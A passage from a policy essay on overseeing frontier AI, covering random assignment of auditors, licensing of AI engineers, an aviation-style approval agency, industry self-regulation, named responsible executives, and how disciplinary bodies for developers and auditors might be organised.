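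The Gujarat study had no group in which clients still chose and paid the auditor but rechecks led to real penalties. For an AI body, this would be the most useful missing comparison, because a well-run disciplinary body would provide roughly those conditions on its own. If such a group had done nearly as well, governments could let clients keep choosing and paying auditors, and concentrate on enforcement.

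#### Five developers and three auditors

In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study. Frontier AI might have five developers that need a yearly audit and only three firms able to do it. If an official drew the auditor by lot each year, a developer would get the same firm again about a third of the time, or half the time if one firm had a conflict of interest. The firms and developers would come to know each other well, but a developer could no longer reward a lenient report by renewing the contract.

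A professional body could not make this change by itself, because it has authority over auditors but not over the developers, who would have to give up choosing them. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose, so a legislature would have to amend them and collect a levy to pay the fees. Developers could fairly object to giving an assigned firm access to their most sensitive systems. The list should therefore include only auditors that have passed a security review, and a developer should be able to reject an auditor by giving a reason, which an official would then check.

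AI audits would be harder to recheck than the pollution audits in Gujarat. The colleges there measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlets and with the same standard procedure, so any large gap between the two readings was suspicious. An inspector could rerun an AI auditor's test on a preserved copy of the model. That would catch invented results, but it would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right test.

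The accuracy bonus is the least suited to AI audits. It worked because the rechecks measured the truth well. If an AI auditor earned more for agreeing with the inspector, she would learn to use the inspector's favorite methods and leave out a strange result that only she had found. Paying for each new weakness would instead reward long lists of trivial ones. A flat fee that covers careful work seems safer until evaluators agree on how to measure what they are looking for.

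It would also take years to find out whether a reform had worked. If developers commissioned six frontier audits a year, and false reports were as common among them as false readings were in Gujarat, there would still be a 13 percent chance of a year with no false reports, so one clean year would prove very little. Regulators will have to judge an AI scheme mostly by examining individual audits closely, because they will never have Gujarat's thousands of readings.

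A disciplinary body would still be needed if auditors were randomly assigned, and it might become more important. A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace one that is slow or incompetent. If an official assigns the auditor, the developer loses that protection, and someone else has to hear its complaint and decide whether the auditor did the job badly or was merely strict. As a simple penalty, the body could also stop assigning work to an auditor without revoking its credential.

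## Could AI developers be licensed and disciplined too?

An auditor can report that a developer has been careless but can't make it stop. A legislature could regulate developers too. It could license the engineers who build frontier models, license the companies that employ them, or require approval for each model before release. An engineer who loses her license must stop work, but her employer can replace her. Revoking the company's license would stop all its work, including that of thousands of employees who did nothing wrong. A regulator that refuses to approve a model can keep it off the market without deciding whether anyone misbehaved.

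### The case for licensing engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing individuals. Sharma (2025) argues that harmful AI comes from engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the disease. Researchers later found basic errors in how developers trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma wants engineers who make such errors to face the same risk to their careers as a negligent doctor.

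Under her plan, AI degrees would require courses in safety, security and ethics, which few require now. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would set licensing requirements and discipline engineers who broke the profession's technical and ethical rules. Colleagues or the public could complain to the board, and its penalties would range from extra training and fines to loss of the license. People harmed by a badly built system could also sue the engineer for malpractice.

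The code would sometimes require an engineer to refuse work. Sharma compares this to the American Medical Association's ban on doctors assisting in torture. Her examples for AI include hiring software that claims to judge applicants' personalities, which she thinks an engineer should refuse to build because it doesn't work.

She prefers licensing people to licensing companies or models partly because engineers make the early choices about data and design, when harm is easiest to prevent. She also worries that licensing only companies would reduce competition, because talented people would have to stay with the established ones. An engineer with a personal license could leave, start a rival and show the license to investors.

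### How a license could help an employee say no

An engineer might need three more weeks to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, while her manager wants her to record the tests as finished so that the company can launch on Thursday. She can object, but most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, and her manager can ask a colleague to record them instead. Whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports the danger, but they don't let her stop the launch.

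If AI engineers were licensed, one who signed a false record could lose her career at every developer, so refusing a manager's order to sign might be safer than obeying it. A colleague asked to sign instead would face the same risk. If the law also required a licensed engineer's signature before release, the manager would have to find someone willing to take that risk. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, calls this a "trump card" over management and points out that a hospital can't cut its budget if that would force its doctors to commit malpractice.

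The same power could extend to company strategy. Sharma argues that if the profession decided that publishing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not force its engineers to do it. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.) This would give the profession a lot of power, and companies could reasonably ask why engineers, rather than elected officials, should make that decision.

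The engineer would need a precise rule. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), a doctor objected to developing a medicine for children because it contained saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee who refuses an order, but held that the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid this research. By contrast, in *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), an accountant said that her employer had dismissed her for refusing to misstate its finances, and Colorado's Supreme Court held that the accountancy board's rules could support her claim.

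Sharma wants AI engineers to promise to "do no harm", but that promise would probably protect them as poorly as it protected the doctor. A rule against recording an unfinished test as finished would be much more useful to the engineer on Wednesday night.

### What happened when Texas licensed software engineers

American engineers have already tried to license people who write software, starting in Texas in 1998. Opponents warned that companies would leave the state, and a bill to halt the licenses died in committee in 1999. In 2002, a member of the state board's advisory committee wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he knew of no evidence that any had. But only 44 people then held a current license with software engineering as their specialty. He thought the process had gone smoothly partly because applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending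 on their degree, could skip the exams.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, decided in May 1999 to oppose licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, explains that when an ACM panel asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, they replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would do this, because software had nothing like the building codes that structural engineers follow. It also noticed that the Texas scheme covered consultants but not engineers employed by companies to build safety-critical systems, so it left out most of the people whose work it was supposed to make safer.

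In *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM, 2002), the ACM's leaders added two objections. Candidates had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The public would also take a license as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the ACM thought the field was too immature to give that assurance.

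Ten state boards later supported a dedicated software engineering exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it over five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). An NCEES official told NSPE's magazine that it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards weren't regulating the profession.

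This history suggests that few people get a credential when employers don't ask for it and the law doesn't require it. It is much weaker evidence about a compulsory license, because nearly all software engineers could work without a license.

The ACM's objection about false assurance is more serious. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding why they work, and that a profession can ban the worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. Some members of the ACM's panel had similarly hoped that licensing would help software engineering mature, but its council thought the likely harm outweighed any benefit. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a license doesn't certify that an engineer's models are safe. A board could still punish engineers now for inventing test results, as it could with auditors.

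### Should courts treat AI engineers like doctors?

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case against a doctor, the jury generally defers to accepted practice in the doctor's field, much as English courts do under *Bolam*. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, asks which rule should apply to AI modelers, the people who choose a model's design, data and training method.

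He thinks courts should defer to a profession when its members must rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are unavoidable despite that judgment, and society can't do without the service. AI modelers only partly meet these conditions. They make some uncertain choices at the start, but training then runs largely without them. Most reuse methods and data that have worked before, and they can measure errors more easily than other software developers can. Experts might therefore agree on standards, and juries could then apply ordinary negligence.

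Choi also argued that AI was not yet essential to society. For now, he favors strict liability, under which someone pays for the harm an AI system causes even if its makers were careful. He cites flying as a precedent, which an influential American legal guide classed as "ultrahazardous" in 1938, partly because people didn't yet depend on it. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he expects courts to move to malpractice rules for matters of judgment and ordinary negligence for matters on which experts agree.

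His argument fits the average modeler better than a frontier team, which may be training a system at a scale nobody has tried. AI has also become more common at work since he wrote, so courts might reach his later stage sooner. But deferring to custom is risky for frontier AI. If every leading lab gave its safety testers one week, an engineer who allowed one week would have followed accepted practice. A disciplinary board should set its own minimum instead of adopting whatever the labs already do.

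Sharma believes that courts will not apply the malpractice standard to AI engineers without a licensing system, but Choi argues that a license is neither necessary nor enough. If Choi is right, a legislature that only wants engineers or companies to pay for harm does not need a licensing board. The remaining reasons to have one are that it can remove someone from the profession before anyone gets hurt and can support an employee who refuses an order.

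### Would it work inside a frontier lab?

Hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and each can blame a fault on somebody else's part. Sharma's answer draws on the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer argued that others had been responsible for the faulty part of the design, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that whoever puts their seal on the final design answers for all of it. An AI engineer who gave final approval to a model could likewise answer for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

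This is fair only if she can see all of that work and delay the launch. Otherwise the company could give the title to a junior employee and blame her when something went wrong. She could require the head of each team to certify its part in writing, and a disciplinary panel could then find out who had misled her.

Executives are a harder problem, because they decide when to launch and how much to spend on safety. Sharma replies that hospital administrators also control budgets, but doctors' professional duties limit what administrators can demand. The comparison works for tasks that only a licensed person may do, but not when a chief executive overrules an engineer's objections and releases the model.

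#### Code that no engineer wrote

AI systems now do much of the work that the license would cover. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its software in May. This is the company's own figure, and it measures only code, not decisions about what to build.

Civil engineers take responsibility for drawings made by assistants or with software by sealing them, provided that they supervised the work. But nobody can closely read everything that a lab's AI systems write, so a rule that only licensed people may write the code would already be out of date. It would make more sense to license the few people who decide which tests a model must pass, whether to trust the results, and whether to release it. If AI systems begin to make those decisions too, the company will be the only sensible target for discipline.

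#### Foreign labs and small developers

A developer could also move the work to an office abroad. A license that applied only to people working in the United States would encourage this, but Congress could require a licensed person's signature on any frontier model sold there, wherever the engineers worked. That requirement wouldn't cover a Chinese developer that published its model for anyone to download. As TechCentral points out, no authority can recall a model once its weights are public.

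Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work, much as medical researchers in a laboratory don't need a medical license. The exemption makes sense for a doctoral student or a volunteer who fixes bugs, but less so for a large company that publishes the weights of a frontier model, which could be more dangerous than a model the company can still switch off. Congress could instead exempt any project, open or not, that uses less than a set amount of computing power for training.

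Start-ups above the threshold would still have to compete for a limited number of licensed people. Sharma admits that professions use licenses to keep out competitors and that some licenses are hard to defend. She notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She suggests giving non-practitioners as many seats on the board as practicing engineers and having the government police anticompetitive rules. Those safeguards would help, but the easiest way to limit the damage is to require fewer licenses.

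### An aviation agency for AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to control the release of models rather than who may build them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

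The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A government agency could do the testing, or authorize and inspect private evaluators. OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, is much weaker on this point because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

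The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the idea as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in "long queues" and that China would not adopt the same constraints. Queues are a real risk if the agency can't hire enough testers, and would hurt a start-up more than Anthropic. Fixed deadlines would reduce the delay, but an understaffed agency might then approve models it had hardly tested.

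The government can already stop a release in a less orderly way. TechCentral reports that in June 2026 the commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models under export controls within days of their launch. Researchers had got one of them to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to disable both models worldwide for about two weeks. It complained that the negotiations to restore them had followed no rules. If an agency published its tests and allowed appeals, a developer could at least use those tests to challenge a decision, though the government would keep its power over exports.

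In aviation, which Amodei uses as a comparison, the FAA licenses pilots and mechanics but not the engineers who design aircraft. Instead, it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees at Boeing had felt undue pressure from the company. In 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with such employees. An AI law could similarly protect the employees who run a developer's safety tests, without licensing every engineer.

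### Can five companies punish one another?

Some of Amodei's rivals would rather give the job to an industry body. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body Demis Hassabis proposed could even coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Such a body could use its rules to fine members or make them correct a problem, and it could probably hire experts faster than the government. But it would have trouble punishing the companies that paid for it.

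If five developers funded a professional body equally, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its income. The expelled company could keep releasing models unless the law made membership compulsory, and it would no longer have to answer the body's questions. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little effect on its budget. A small AI body would also depend on its members for expertise and access to their models, so it would have good reason to settle for a private warning.

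The other four members might want a long suspension, which would give them time to take the accused company's customers. Suspending a competitor for that reason would be unfair and could break antitrust law. But the members are more likely to be too lenient, because each knows that it may be accused later.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that international standards bodies in finance worked because breaking their rules had real consequences. Under voluntary compliance, he told TechCentral, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". An industry body would be more credible with compulsory fees and panelists from outside the industry. It could start with penalties short of expulsion, such as publishing its findings or placing a monitor in the company. A government agency would have to be ready to act on anything a developer refused to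 accept.

Government agencies can also be reluctant to punish a developer. Officials who rely on a company's models for defense work may not want to shut them off, and punishing the whole company would hurt customers and staff who had no part in the misconduct. That is a good reason to hold individual executives responsible.

### Naming the responsible executive

Financial regulators register people as well as firms, as FINRA does with brokers. Since 2016, British banks have needed regulators' approval for the people in their most senior jobs, and each of those managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

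The British bank TSB is an example involving technology. In 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer at the time, hadn't written the software, but his job included checking that the bank's main supplier could run it. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

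A frontier developer could similarly have to name one executive who approves releases, another who protects the models from theft, and a third who makes sure auditors get complete and accurate information. These executives wouldn't need an engineering license. A regulator could fine them or bar them from senior jobs at any registered developer. If a company hid a bad test result from its auditor, the regulator could punish both the company and the third executive, if that executive ordered the concealment or failed to prevent it.

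This would also give the engineer with the unfinished pathogen tests more protection than a license alone. She could send a written objection to the executive who approves releases, and the law would need to bar the company from punishing her for sending it. The executive could still overrule her, but he could not claim that nobody had warned him, and he would have to explain his decision if the model caused harm.

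The system has limits. A founder who controls the company's shares could lose his position and still choose his successor. Companies might also name someone too junior to stop a launch, so the regulator should check that each person has real authority before approving them. And executives who fear punishment may produce excessive paperwork to prove they took reasonable steps. British banks have complained about the cost of this, but a handful of AI developers would have far fewer people to register.

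### One body or two?

A single body for auditors and developers would be convenient. If an executive hid a test result and the auditor never asked for it, investigators could collect both companies' emails in one investigation. With two bodies, the same witnesses might have to testify twice, and each side could blame the other before a panel with no power over the party being blamed. One body would also need fewer specialists, who are scarce in this field.

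The main objection is that developers would help control the people who check their work, as they would in SAFA, the labs' planned body. An auditor who depended on developers for her credential as well as her contracts would have even more reason to soften a harsh report. Auditors, in turn, could hardly judge a developer fairly while hoping for its next contract.

An industry body should not discipline both AI developers and auditors. Developers could run a body that writes common safety rules and holds its members to them, as long as it had no say over auditors' credentials. A separate body should discipline auditors, with no developers on its board and no funding that developers could withdraw.

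A government agency could supervise both developers and auditors, because neither group would appoint the agency's leaders. In American finance, the SEC similarly oversees both listed companies and the PCAOB. In the case of the hidden test result, an AI agency could order the developer to produce its records, then share them with the auditors' body. That body would decide whether the auditor should have asked for the result, and the agency would deal with the developer and its executive.

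If the agency also approved models, it would have its own conflict of interest. An auditor who reported that an approved model was dangerous would be criticizing the agency as well as the developer. The officials who approved the model should have no part in any later complaint against that auditor.
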